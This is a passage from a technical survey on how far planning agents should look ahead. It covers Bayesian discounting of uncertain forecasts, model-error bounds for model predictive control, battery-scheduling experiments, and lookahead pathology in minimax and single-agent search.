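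The difference matters just as much for penalties. An agent with a low discount factor treats a distant traffic jam as nearly harmless, whereas a Bayesian agent replaces a doubtful traffic forecast with the usual level of traffic. A planner that adds a value function at the end of a rollout does something similar, but it switches abruptly from trusting the forecast fully to ignoring it.

### Uncertainty about whether the reward will arrive

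Sozou (1998) derived the same curve from a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose something may happen that prevents the agent from ever collecting its reward, and that the risk per unit of time, the *hazard rate* λ, is constant. The agent can still collect after a delay t with probability e^(−λt), which is the same as discounting with γ = e^(−λ). If the agent doesn't know λ, it has to average this probability over all the rates it considers possible. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, reproduce Sozou's result for rates that follow an exponential distribution with mean k:

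∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

With k = 0.1, a reward 50 steps away has a weight of 0.17. An agent that treated 0.1 as the certain rate would give it a weight of 0.007, which is too low by a factor of about 25. It would ignore the possibility that the hazard is low, in which case the reward will probably arrive. So treating a best estimate as certain can also make an agent too short-sighted. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that the curve approaches ordinary exponential discounting as the agent becomes surer of the rate.

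Neither of these agents cares less about the future. The one that shrinks noisy forecasts would respond more strongly to distant rewards if it could forecast them better, and it would give up some reward for a better forecast. The one that faces a hazard would give up some reward for protection against it. An impatient agent, by contrast, would prefer the earlier reward even if it knew both rewards exactly and was certain to receive them.

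A designer should also judge the two agents differently. A hazard prevents some rewards from arriving, so the designer should account for it in the evaluation as well as in the plan. Forecast noise doesn't change what the agent receives, so the evaluation should count distant rewards in full.

Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment with monkeys that suggests some apparent impatience comes from poor forecasting. In an abstract choice task on a computer, the monkeys behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10 per cent per second. When the same monkeys faced choices with similar timing in a foraging task, they discounted very little.

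### When the prior is wrong

Even a correct prior leads to mistakes in exceptional cases. In an example from Gabaix and Laibson, a driver sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving now means a loss of 2 and hitting the hole would mean a loss of 4, but the average loss from a pothole is only 1. The distant view is so noisy that the driver's estimate of the loss averages 1.3, and the driver hits the hole. If the prior is right, only about one pothole in 740 is this bad, so staying on course is the best choice given what the driver knows. On a road with many deep potholes, the same policy would lead to large losses.

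A designer can estimate a prior from past cases. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, do this for online experiments at Meta, which launches the changes that score best. They warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, perhaps especially for options selected because they scored well. Their method therefore adjusts the shrinkage for each experiment. In a later paper with the same title, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that the method reduces bias more than existing methods, even when its assumptions are substantially wrong.

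Planning is harder because the action that looks best may be one that the data rarely cover. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could raise employment above the level of random assignment. The standard method, which learns a model, optimises the assignment and uses predictions to evaluate the result, produced an estimated gain of around 60 per cent. Published estimates of the gain from such programmes range from 22 to 75 per cent.

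Bastani and colleagues also prove that such false gains can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate and calibrated on past data and the designer uses different data to evaluate the policy than to choose it. One cause is shrinkage itself. A learning method that pulls uncertain estimates towards zero is biased wherever the truth is not close to zero, and an optimiser picks the decisions that this bias makes look good. A Bayesian robot would make the same mistake if it assumed that unfamiliar lanes were like average streets when most were worse.

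*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by starting with the wrong prior. The agent uses *Thompson sampling*, which means it repeatedly draws a model from its current beliefs and acts as if that model were true. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent makes H decisions, and its prior misplaces a share ε of the probability, it earns at most 2H²ε less than it would with the right prior. At ε = 0.01, that is 2 out of a possible 10 over 10 decisions. Over 50 decisions, the limit equals the largest possible total, so it rules out no loss. The loss does grow with the square of H in the worst case, but H is the number of decisions, not how far ahead the agent looks.

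An agent may also hold a false belief that it never tests. AIXI is a theoretical agent that plans using a prior over all computable worlds. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a prior under which AIXI believes that deviating from a certain policy will probably lead to zero reward forever. AIXI therefore follows the policy and never finds evidence against the belief.

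A long horizon can increase the effect of such a false fear. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step and can take a one-off bonus of 5, but wrongly believes that taking it has a 10 per cent chance of ending all later rewards. At γ = 0.99 it expects to lose 9.9, so it refuses the bonus. At γ = 0.9 it expects to lose 0.9, so it takes the bonus.

### When the agent can't do the calculation

A Bayesian planner must account for how its beliefs will change as it acts, so its state must include everything it has observed. With two actions and ten possible results of each, there are about ten trillion possible histories after ten steps. Guez, Silver and Dayan therefore approximate the calculation in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012). Their method, BAMCP, draws one model from the agent's beliefs for each simulation, uses it throughout, and averages the results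 of many simulations.

Keeping the same model throughout a simulation is important for the same reason as in Sozou's calculation. If the agent averaged its models at every step, it would treat an unknown hazard rate as known and undervalue the distant future.

On a standard maze task, BAMCP earned a total reward of 965, compared with 818 for the next best method. Guez and colleagues prove that it approaches the ideal Bayesian plan as the number of simulations grows. BAMCP stops a simulation early only once discounting has made any further reward negligible. At γ = 0.95, with a cut-off at 1 per cent of the largest reward, it stops after 90 steps. This depth depends on the task's discount factor, not on how accurate the models are.

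The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs and its updates are exact, which is unrealistic for large neural networks. Ni and colleagues tested the Bayesian approach in practice with their NEUBAY agent. They acknowledge that an agent with correct beliefs should use rollouts that run to the end of the task, but that compounding error makes these unreliable.

### Learning that pays off later

Trying something new often costs reward now and pays off only later. In an example from Tannira and Bettencourt, a safe option pays a fixed amount per step. A risky option pays 1 per step if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and one try reveals which. Suppose the safe option pays 0.5 and the risky one has a 20 per cent chance of being good. Trying it costs 0.3 in expected reward. In return, there is a 20 per cent chance of gaining 0.5 at every later step, which is worth 0.1 per step on average. The try is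 worthwhile if

0.1γ/(1 − γ) > 0.3

which means a γ above 0.75, or an effective horizon of at least 4 steps. If the safe option pays 0.8, γ has to be above 0.94 and the horizon at least 16 steps.

A short horizon can therefore perpetuate itself, because an agent that plans only a few steps ahead for lack of data also has little reason to collect more. Gabaix and Laibson's weights don't include this effect, because Gabaix and Laibson assume, when they extend their result to a series of decisions, that the agent acts as if it will learn nothing new.

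A long horizon doesn't guarantee enough exploration either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that an agent maximising expected reward under its prior may explore too little to ever reach optimal behaviour, because the prior's bias can persist indefinitely.

### The case for a short horizon in a limited agent

One can accept the Bayesian ideal and still defend a short horizon for agents that can't reach it, as Gabaix and Laibson do in an extension of their model. The value of a future event depends on many details, and imagining each one takes more effort the further away the event is. Suppose an event has 20 relevant details, and the agent can simulate one detail for 100 steps or several for proportionally fewer. It can consider all 20 details of an event 5 steps away, but only 10 at 10 steps and 2 at 50 steps. They show that spending less total effort on distant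 events can be optimal, provided that the benefit of an extra detail doesn't rise too steeply when the agent knows only a few.

A lower discount factor γ acts like a constant risk that the task will end, so planning with one can also partly make up for dangers that the robot's model omits, such as breakdowns.

Rathnam and colleagues' result implies that a lower discount factor also works as a crude prior, which a designer can use by setting a single number. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, shortening the horizon controlled overfitting without any knowledge of which transitions were likely. A full Bayesian planner would have needed a prior over all the transitions.

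Short plans are also easier to test without a model. When past decisions were random, Bastani and colleagues favour *inverse probability weighting*, which evaluates a new policy using only the recorded cases where the past decision matched the policy's own. If the records contain random choices between two actions, one sequence in four will match a two-step plan, but only one in 1,024 will match a ten-step plan. A designer who trusts neither the model nor the prior may therefore have enough data to check the short plan but not the long one.

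## Planning a few steps and replanning after each action

An agent whose distant predictions are unreliable can carry out the beginning of each plan and then replan. In *receding-horizon control*, it plans H steps ahead, takes the first action, observes the result and plans again from there. Engineers also call this *model predictive control* and have used it in industrial processes since the late 1970s.

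The delivery robot might plan ten minutes ahead, drive for one minute, look at the traffic and make a new ten-minute plan. An hour's trip then takes sixty plans, each starting from the robot's real position. In the growth formula's example with L = 1.1 and a one-step error of 0.001, a rollout can be off by as much as 3.0 after 60 steps, but by at most 0.016 after ten. Each observation removes the error that has built up, so the model only has to be accurate for ten steps at a time.

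Replanning doesn't remove errors that recur in every plan. If the model always predicts that a jam will clear in eight minutes, the robot will wait, make the same false prediction a minute later and wait again. The first action depends on the whole plan, including its least reliable steps, so the designer still has to choose the plan's length.

### A bound for lookahead with a value estimate

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, give a bound for an agent that simulates H steps and adds a learned value at the end. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most

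2/(1 − γᴴ) × [C + ε_p/2 + γᴴε_v]

where C = ε_m(R_max Σ tγᵗ + V_max Hγᴴ), with t running from 0 to H−1.

Here ε_m is the largest share of probability that the model misplaces per step, and ε_v is the largest error in the value function. Rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and value estimates between 0 and V_max. C covers the model's errors, which may put up to tε_m of the probability in the wrong states after t steps. The value error has a weight of γᴴ, as in training rollouts. The remaining term, ε_p, is how far the search falls short of the best plan in the model.

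Sikchi and colleagues state this bound for an agent that replans after every action, but the factor 1/(1 − γᴴ) is correct only if the agent carries out all H actions before it plans again. Suppose the robot can hand over a parcel for 16 points at any step, and nothing else earns a reward. It plans two steps ahead with a perfect model and γ = 0.9. Its value function is correct for the state before the handover, but assigns 1 to the state just after the handover and −1 to the state one step later, although both are worth 0.

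Handing over now scores 16 − 0.81 = 15.19. Waiting one step and then handing over scores 14.4 + 0.81 = 15.21. The robot therefore waits, and because it makes the same comparison at every step, it never hands over. It loses all 16 points, although the bound on the loss is only 8.5. It would have lost 1.6 if it had carried out its whole plan. For an agent that replans after every action, the factor in the bound must be 1/(1 − γ), which raises the bound to 16.2 here.

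The table uses this corrected factor. It assumes γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1, value estimates of at most 4, a model that puts a thousandth of the probability on the wrong outcomes at each step, and a perfect search.

| Steps H | Bound, value error 0.1 | Bound, value error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| 11 | 1.45 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 1.77 | 1.76 |

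If the model stays the same, halving the error in the value function shortens the best horizon from 11 steps to 3. A designer who improves the value function should therefore consider simulating fewer steps.

The best horizon also depends on how large the value estimates can be. Suppose they can reach 10, the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step with γ = 0.9. Then every extra step lowers the bound if the value error is above 0.09, the error that the simulation lemma gives for this model, while a single step is best if the value error is smaller. In the table, estimates can't exceed 4, so ending the rollout limits the error that a misplaced state can cause, which makes an intermediate length best.

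Experiments by Sikchi and colleagues support using a value function at the end of a short plan. On their simulated robots, a planner with the same horizon but no value function did badly. In a driving task, a model car learned to drift round a circle only when its planner had a value function, because drifting requires looking further ahead than the simulated steps reach. They also added planning to two offline learning methods without retraining the policies, which raised the average score by 16 per cent for one method and 29 per cent for the other. The gains were large on some of the hopper datasets but about 1 per cent or less on the half-cheetah's medium dataset.

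With this kind of planner, value estimates can also be wrong because the agent learns its value function for a separate policy while the planner chooses the actions. The recorded data may therefore not cover what that policy would do. Sikchi and colleagues call this *actor divergence* and reduce it by keeping the planner's actions close to the policy's. Without this restriction, their agent learned poorly on the walker.

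*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) instead changes how the agent trains its value function, among other things. On a task in which a humanoid robot must balance, removing that change cut the average score from 387 to 186. The size of the effect is uncertain because scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 255 for the full method.

If the model is exact, a longer plan should only help, but it takes more computing. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) studied a planner that takes over when a learned policy is about to do something unsafe. They prove that as the planner looks further ahead, the reward lost during these interventions shrinks exponentially, while the computing required grows exponentially. In practice, a short plan was enough when combined with a learned estimate of the value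 of its final state. On 13 benchmarks, the agent received 29 per cent more reward than one that switched to a cautious backup policy, such as braking to a halt.

### How much a distant forecast affects the present action

The lookahead bound is not very informative for tasks with γ close to 1, where γᴴ stays large for hundreds of steps. Results from control theory show that errors in distant forecasts can be nearly harmless even without discounting, because the agent can adjust later. For example, a shop that reorders every day has little reason to change today's order because of a doubtful forecast for next month.

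*Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a controller that receives forecasts for the next k steps, finds the plan with the lowest cost, takes the first action and repeats. The paper measures the controller's *regret*, which is its extra cost compared with a controller that knows the whole future. In a linear system, an error in the forecast τ steps ahead changes the present action by at most a constant times λ^τ times the error, where λ is below 1 and depends on the system and its costs.

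So distant forecasts matter if their errors grow faster than their influence fades. The next table shows the product of error and influence for λ = 0.8, with the initial error and the constant both set to 1.

| Steps ahead | Error stays the same | Error grows 10% per step | Error grows 30% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 1.48 |
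| 20 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 2.19 |

In the first two cases, poor forecasts of the distant future barely affect the agent's next action, so including them does little harm. In the last case, the worst forecasts have the most influence, so the agent should leave them out.

The loss from stopping too early also shrinks as the agent plans further ahead. With perfect forecasts, the bound on regret falls in proportion to λᵏ. If forecasts are equally good at every distance and their errors are small, the horizon that minimises the bound grows with the logarithm of their accuracy. At λ = 0.8, cutting the average squared error to a tenth lengthens this horizon by about ten steps. Planning a few steps more or fewer than this horizon makes little difference to the bound.

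These results assume that the agent can steer the system to any state within a few steps, that costs rise at least in proportion to the square of the deviation from the ideal, and that the horizon exceeds a minimum length. If the agent knows the dynamics and forecasts only outside influences, such as demand or the weather, the results hold for forecast errors of any size.

A learned model usually has errors in the dynamics themselves, and in that case Lin and colleagues also require the errors to be small. If a controller's model of how its actions affect the system is bad enough, it can't keep the system stable, however often it replans. For nonlinear systems with limits on states or actions, the errors must also be small, and each plan must end near the state that the best possible controller would have reached, which the agent usually doesn't know.

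One of their examples shows how limits on the actions can stop the influence from fading. A store can hold between −1 and 1 units of stock relative to its normal level and can change it by at most 0.8 per step. The ideal level alternates between 0.8 and −0.8, so after the first step the store always changes its stock by the full 0.8. Suppose the required stock at the end of a 20-step plan rises by 0.02. The later steps are already at the limit and can't make up the difference, so the stock has to be 0.02 higher than before at every step, starting with the first. In a similar system with a limit in only one direction, the influence fades.

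The delivery robot's choice between the ring road and the centre doesn't meet these conditions either. The robot has to take one or the other, and switching after twenty minutes wastes a lot of time. A false forecast for the fiftieth minute can therefore decide which way it turns at the depot. Once it is on the ring road, the same forecast has little effect on which lane it chooses.

### Changing only the planning horizon

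*HaM-World* tested the effect of the planning horizon on its own. It took agents that had learned four simulated control tasks while planning 6 steps ahead, kept their networks fixed, and changed only how far ahead they planned during the test.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
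| Half-cheetah running | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Finger spinning an object | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% |
| Arm reaching a target | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |

Planning 20 steps ahead took about three to five times as long and gave worse results than planning 6 steps ahead on three of the four tasks. The gains at 12 and 14 steps are about 1.2 and 1.4 times the standard deviation between training runs, and the optimizer's curse may account for part of them.

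Model error is one explanation for the decline at 20 steps. On the finger task, the prediction error was about eight times as large at 20 steps as at 5, a steeper rise than on the other three tasks. But the arm task had the largest error at 20 steps and lost far less of its return than the finger task did. The errors are in the model's internal units, so comparisons between tasks are only rough.

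A longer plan is also harder to find. The planner draws 128 candidate lists of actions, keeps the 16 best, draws new lists near those and repeats this for six rounds. It uses the same number of candidates at every horizon. If half of the possible actions at each step are good, one in 64 random 6-step lists contains only good actions, so 128 candidates should include two on average. For 20-step lists, it is about one in a million. The planner does better because it refines its candidates and gets some from a learned policy, but the search still becomes harder as the plan gets longer. This is why ε_p grows with H in the lookahead bound, and why the best depth in the RockSample tests rose with the number of simulations.

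The training also favoured short horizons. The model was trained on sequences of 8 steps, so it never learned to predict 20 steps ahead. An agent trained with longer sequences, and with more candidates for longer plans, might do well at 20 steps. The experiment shows that lengthening the horizon of an already trained agent can make it perform much worse, but not how much of the decline comes from model error.

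Nobody varied TD-MPC2's planning horizon in these experiments, but doing so would help separate the two causes. *HaM-World* reports that TD-MPC2's model error on the finger task rose only from 3.5 at 3 steps to 3.9 at 20. If TD-MPC2's return also collapsed at 20 steps, growing model error would be an unlikely cause.

*TD-MPC2* (2023), a different system, plans 3 steps ahead by default, which is shorter than the best horizon on any of the four tasks. At γ = 0.99, the learned value it adds after those steps has a weight of 97 per cent. Its predecessor, in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022), simulated 5 steps. The 2022 paper also tested a planner on the true simulator for comparison, but limited it to 10 steps because of the computation required. So a short default may reflect a good value function or limited computing power, rather than a model that fails after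 three steps.

Frequent replanning can also make up for a planner that often picks the wrong plan. In another test, *HaM-World* and TD-MPC2 each ranked the same 64 candidate plans from 600 starting states. HaM-World ranked the truly best plan first 33 per cent of the time, and TD-MPC2 did so 15 per cent of the time. Both rates are poor for an agent that has to carry out a whole plan, but an agent that replans needs only a reasonable first action each time.

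### Scheduling a battery with price forecasts

*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search problem because its planner uses an exact optimisation method instead of sampling. The study simulates trading electricity with batteries, buying when it is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Every three hours, the planner receives a new forecast of hourly prices, makes a new plan and carries out only the first three hours of it.

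They define two horizons. The *effective planning horizon* is the shortest one that earns nearly the maximum profit when forecasts are perfect. It depends on the battery and the pattern of prices, and is unrelated to the effective horizon 1/(1−γ). The *optimal planning horizon* is the one that earns the most with the planner's actual, imperfect forecasts. The difference between them, the *uncertainty gap*, is the stretch of the future that would be useful to know but that the planner can't forecast well enough to use.

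The main experiments used two weeks of artificial prices and simulated forecasts by adding random errors that grew for hours further ahead. The table shows the optimal planning horizon, in hours, for prices modelled on the Estonian day-ahead market. An error level of 1 roughly matches real forecasts in that market. Level 10 roughly matches forecasts in the balancing market, where grid operators buy power at short notice.

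| Time to charge fully | Error level 0.1 | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 11 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 hours | 26 | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 hours | 29 | 9 | 11 | 5 |

Larger forecast errors generally shortened the best planning horizon, most of all for slow batteries. With nearly perfect forecasts, a slow battery benefits from looking more than a day ahead, because it needs hours to prepare for a price peak. With poor forecasts, all four batteries did best when planning 4 or 5 hours ahead.

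The exact figures are less certain than they look, because each setting used only one set of random forecasts and profit often changed little across a wide range of horizons. For the 4-hour battery at level 1, for example, a 14-hour horizon earned almost as much as a 19-hour one.

de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the test with real prices and forecasts. In the next table, the loss is the fall from the highest revenue to the lowest revenue at any longer horizon they tried.

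| Time to charge fully | Day-ahead: best horizon | Day-ahead: loss | Balancing: best horizon | Balancing: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 hours | 0.2% | 4 hours | 6.4% |
| 2 hours | 7 hours | 9.0% | 4 hours | 78.7% |
| 4 hours | 10 hours | 5.4% | 5 hours | 43.7% |
| 6 hours | 18 hours | 1.0% | 5 hours | 34.6% |

Looking too far ahead cost at most 9 per cent of revenue with day-ahead forecasts, but could cost most of it with balancing forecasts, which become unreliable within hours. The balancing figures come from applying real prices to simple buying and selling, without that market's own rules, so they don't estimate what an operator would lose.

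For the 6-hour battery in the day-ahead market, the best horizon was 18 hours with real forecasts but 9 with artificial ones, even though both had about the same average error over a day. Real prices follow a daily pattern, so real forecasts for distant hours stay more accurate than artificial ones. A designer therefore needs to know how the error changes for hours further ahead, because relying on the average error alone can lead them to choose a horizon half as long as the best one.

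These losses are consistent with Lin and colleagues' theorems, because a battery that trades on price doesn't meet their conditions. Its profit is proportional to the amount it trades, so a small change in the forecast can switch the best action from charging at full power to selling at full power. It also often runs at its limits, like the store in their counterexample. The risk is greatest when price differences are small, because a modest error can then turn a profitable trade into a loss. In one such case, with forecasts as good as those in the day-ahead market, planning too far ahead cost a 4-hour battery 30 per cent of its revenue.

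Two features of the planner may exaggerate the effect of the horizon. It gives no value to energy left in the battery at the end of a plan, so short plans sell everything and miss later peaks. Estimating the value of that energy would probably make short horizons more profitable. The planner also treats every forecast as certain. Gabaix and Laibson's method would pull doubtful forecasts towards the usual price for that hour, which might make long horizons less harmful. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest gradually reducing the influence of distant hours instead of cutting them off, but they haven't tested this.

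## Deeper search in game trees with imperfect evaluations

A chess program can compute exactly which position each move leads to, so its model has no errors. It still has to stop searching long before the game ends and estimate who is winning. With an exact model, the bound for lookahead with a value estimate falls as the agent looks further ahead, because discounting reduces the effect of error in the final estimate. But chess programs don't discount, because a win on move 80 counts as much as a win on move 20. Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently found that in some games, searching deeper makes the chosen move worse.

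### Minimax search

A game-playing program considers its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, down to a fixed depth. An *evaluation function* scores each position at that depth, as the value function does at the end of the delivery robot's rollout. *Minimax* search works backwards from these scores. A position gets the highest score among the positions that can follow it if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's, because the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the program. Suppose one move allows replies that score −5 and 2, and another allows replies that score 3 and 1. The moves are worth −5 and 1, so the program plays the second.

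### How maxima and minima amplify errors

Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) analyse a two-level game tree in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*. Each position is either won or lost for the program, and the evaluation function has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it. The program chooses between two moves, and the opponent then has two possible replies. After the first move, the program is winning whichever reply the opponent chooses. After the second, one reply leaves the program winning and the other leaves it losing, so the second move is a mistake.

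- The search misjudges the first move if it misjudges either reply, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent.
- It misjudges the second move only if it gets the losing reply wrong and the winning reply right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent.
- It wrongly concludes that the program is losing if both moves look lost, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.91, or 17.3 per cent.

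Evaluating the starting position directly, without any search, would have been wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

Searching deeper also makes the choice of move worse. If the program evaluates only the positions after its own moves, and picks at random when their evaluations are equal, it finds the winning move 90 per cent of the time. This falls to 86 per cent if it also searches the replies. Suppose the tree continues in the same way, so that a player with a won position always has one winning move and one losing move.

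| Moves searched | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 6 | 67% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 53% |

After ten moves, the program does little better than tossing a coin.

Deeper search adds error in positions where every move loses. The search judges such a position correctly only if it evaluates every move as losing, so one mistake makes the result wrong. With two moves available, looking one move ahead raises the error from 10 to 19 per cent if both moves lose. It lowers the error to 9 per cent if one move wins and to 1 per cent if both do. Zuckerman and colleagues point out that any interesting game must contain lost positions, since otherwise the player to move would always win.

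### What Beal and Nau proved

Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, reprints his 1980 analysis of a tree in which every position offers b moves. He assumed that a fixed share k of positions are lost for the player to move. A position is lost only if all b moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent, so k must satisfy (1 − k)ᵇ = k. If evaluation errors are rare and independent, each extra move of search multiplies the error rate by

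bk / (1 − k)

which is always above 1 when there are at least two moves. Deeper search can therefore help in this model only if the evaluation function is more accurate for later positions. The last column of the table gives the reduction in its error rate, per move, that would exactly cancel the growth.

| Moves per position | Growth in error per move searched | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
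| 2 | 1.24 times | 19% |
| 5 | 1.62 times | 38% |
| 10 | 1.97 times | 49% |
| 20 | 2.37 times | 58% |
| 40 | 2.82 times | 64% |

So even an agent with a perfect model can play worse by looking further ahead. This happens when deeper search amplifies evaluation errors faster than the evaluations improve with depth.

In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved a similar result about the choice of move. He studied an infinite family of trees that includes the tree in the two-move example. For almost every evaluation function and all but finitely many of these trees, the chance of a correct choice approaches that of a random choice as the search gets deeper, provided the search doesn't reach the end of the game. Deeper search makes it more likely that all the available moves get the same score, and the program then has to pick one at random. Researchers call this effect *lookahead pathology*.

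### Why chess programs benefit from deeper search

Chess programs almost always play better when they search deeper, so these models must leave out something important. They may ignore that evaluations get better as the game nears its end. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, tested this on a game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is filled at random with ones and zeros, and the players take turns cutting it in half and discarding one half. The number on the last square decides who wins. The evaluation function counts the remaining ones and becomes much more accurate towards the end.

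The improvement wasn't enough. Deeper search tended to help with seven or fewer moves left. In longer games, up to the 15 moves that Nau could calculate, it did harm increasingly often unless the search came close to the end of the game.

Another explanation is that neighbouring positions in real games have related values. A chess move changes only a small part of the board, so a player who is far ahead stays ahead after most moves. Nau devised a variant of Pearl's game in which neighbouring positions have related values, and the pathology disappeared.

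Related values help because they give the winning side several ways to win. Suppose the program is in a lost position, and after each of its two moves the opponent has two winning replies. With the same 10 per cent error rate, the search misjudges a move only if it misjudges both replies, which happens 1 per cent of the time. With two such moves, it misjudges the program's position about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without search.

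In 1982, Beal changed his model so that all moves led to the same result in a share of the positions. With 16 moves per position, deeper search reduced the error once that share exceeded about 30 per cent. Beal then examined the chess endgame of king and pawn against king, for which the correct result of every position is known. With the pawn on the edge of the board, all moves led to the same result in 17,773 of 20,643 positions, compared with around 5,000 if the results had been scattered at random. He estimated the share for this endgame at 70 to 80 per cent, enough for deeper search to help at any number of moves per position.

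Some lines of play also end early, such as when a blunder allows immediate checkmate. In 1983, Pearl suggested that these *traps* give the search some scores that are certain to be right. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that a pathological tree stops being pathological if each position has a high enough chance of ending the game.

Finally, deeper search can improve a program's moves even when it makes the scores less accurate. Zuckerman and colleagues describe an experiment showing that this could happen in the chess endgame of king and rook against king. The evaluation function was biased in much the same way for all positions at the search depth, so the bias did not change their order. Errors shared by all candidate plans were similarly harmless in the LeWorldModel experiments.

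### Pathology in real games

These explanations don't rule out pathology in particular positions. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) used simulations and tests on two chess endgames, a modified version of the African board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a single player slides numbered tiles into order. In all three games, looking further ahead made decisions worse in some situations.

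Zuckerman and colleagues report that 5.5 to 9.2 per cent of positions were pathological in the chess endgames and 19.7 per cent in the 8-puzzle. Deeper search still helped in the chess endgames overall. Kalah was pathological throughout the game when positions offered enough moves. In the simulations, pathology was more common and more severe when positions had more moves, when neighbouring positions were less related, and when the evaluation function had fewer distinct scores and so produced more ties.

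If only some positions are pathological, a program can search less deeply there and keep its full depth elsewhere. Zuckerman and colleagues' program does this by storing an estimated error rate with every score. At each position, it keeps either the search result or a direct evaluation, whichever has the lower estimated error. In the two-level example, it would evaluate the first move directly, with an error of 10 per cent instead of 19. The error for the starting position would then be 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1 per cent, instead of 17.3.

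They tested the method on 5,000 random 11-move games of Pearl's type, with an evaluation function that was wrong 20 per cent of the time. When both methods searched seven moves ahead, theirs made over 20 per cent more correct decisions than minimax. It also beat minimax at kalah at every depth they tried.

These comparisons gave both programs the same depth, which favours the new method. Minimax programs normally use *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips moves that can't affect the result. The new method needs error estimates for those moves, so it can't skip them and would search less deeply in the same time. It also assumes that errors are independent, but an evaluation function that misjudges one position is likely to misjudge similar ones.

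### Searching without an opponent

Bulitko and colleagues (2003) showed in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* that lookahead pathology can occur without an opponent, when a single agent looks for the lowest-cost path to a goal. They showed that it can occur even if the agent's estimates never exceed the true cost and are consistent with one another.

Luštrek and Bulitko, in *Thinking Too Much*, looked for the effect on five maps from a commercial computer game. An agent had to solve 1,000 problems with shortest paths of 90 to 100 units. It searched between 1 and 10 moves ahead and estimated the remaining distance as if there were no obstacles. It then walked all the way to the most promising place at the edge of its search before searching again. As it went, it raised estimates that had proved too low.

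In 92.8 per cent of the problems, at least one increase in depth made the path longer. This is a lenient test, since each problem offered nine chances for an increase to do harm. When Luštrek and Bulitko instead placed the agent at individual points on the maps and checked only its next move, a deeper search replaced a correct move with a wrong one at just 3.9 per cent of them. Most of the trouble therefore came from how the agent used its searches:

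- An agent that searched ten moves ahead also walked ten moves before it searched again. When the agent searched after every move, the share of problems with a longer path at some greater depth fell to 39.8 per cent. Its paths were also 1.5 to 2.6 times shorter at depths above one, but it had to examine up to 4.5 times as many states per problem.
- An agent with a short search revisited the same places more often, so it corrected more of its estimates. Measured by the share of wrong moves, 93.7 per cent of problems were pathological. This fell to 70.4 per cent when Luštrek and Bulitko ignored the corrections in judging the moves.
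- The estimates were too optimistic, and a deeper search has more of them to choose from. It is therefore more likely to pick a place whose distance it badly underestimates, which is a form of the optimizer's curse.

To test the last explanation, they raised each estimate so that it was too high by as much as it had been too low. The agent then found nearly optimal paths, although path length still increased at least once in 86.2 per cent of problems. A designer couldn't use these estimates in practice, because calculating them requires the true distances.

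The first result supports replanning after every action. It also shows that a test of search depth can be misleading if the agent carries out more of its plan whenever it looks further ahead.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Many programs use *Monte Carlo tree search* instead of minimax. The program repeatedly follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that have scored well or that it has rarely tried. Each time, it adds one new position, evaluates it, and updates the average score of every position on the path. With enough repetitions, the usual version, UCT, finds the best move. However, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) shows that UCT's choices can get worse with more repetitions before they reach that point.

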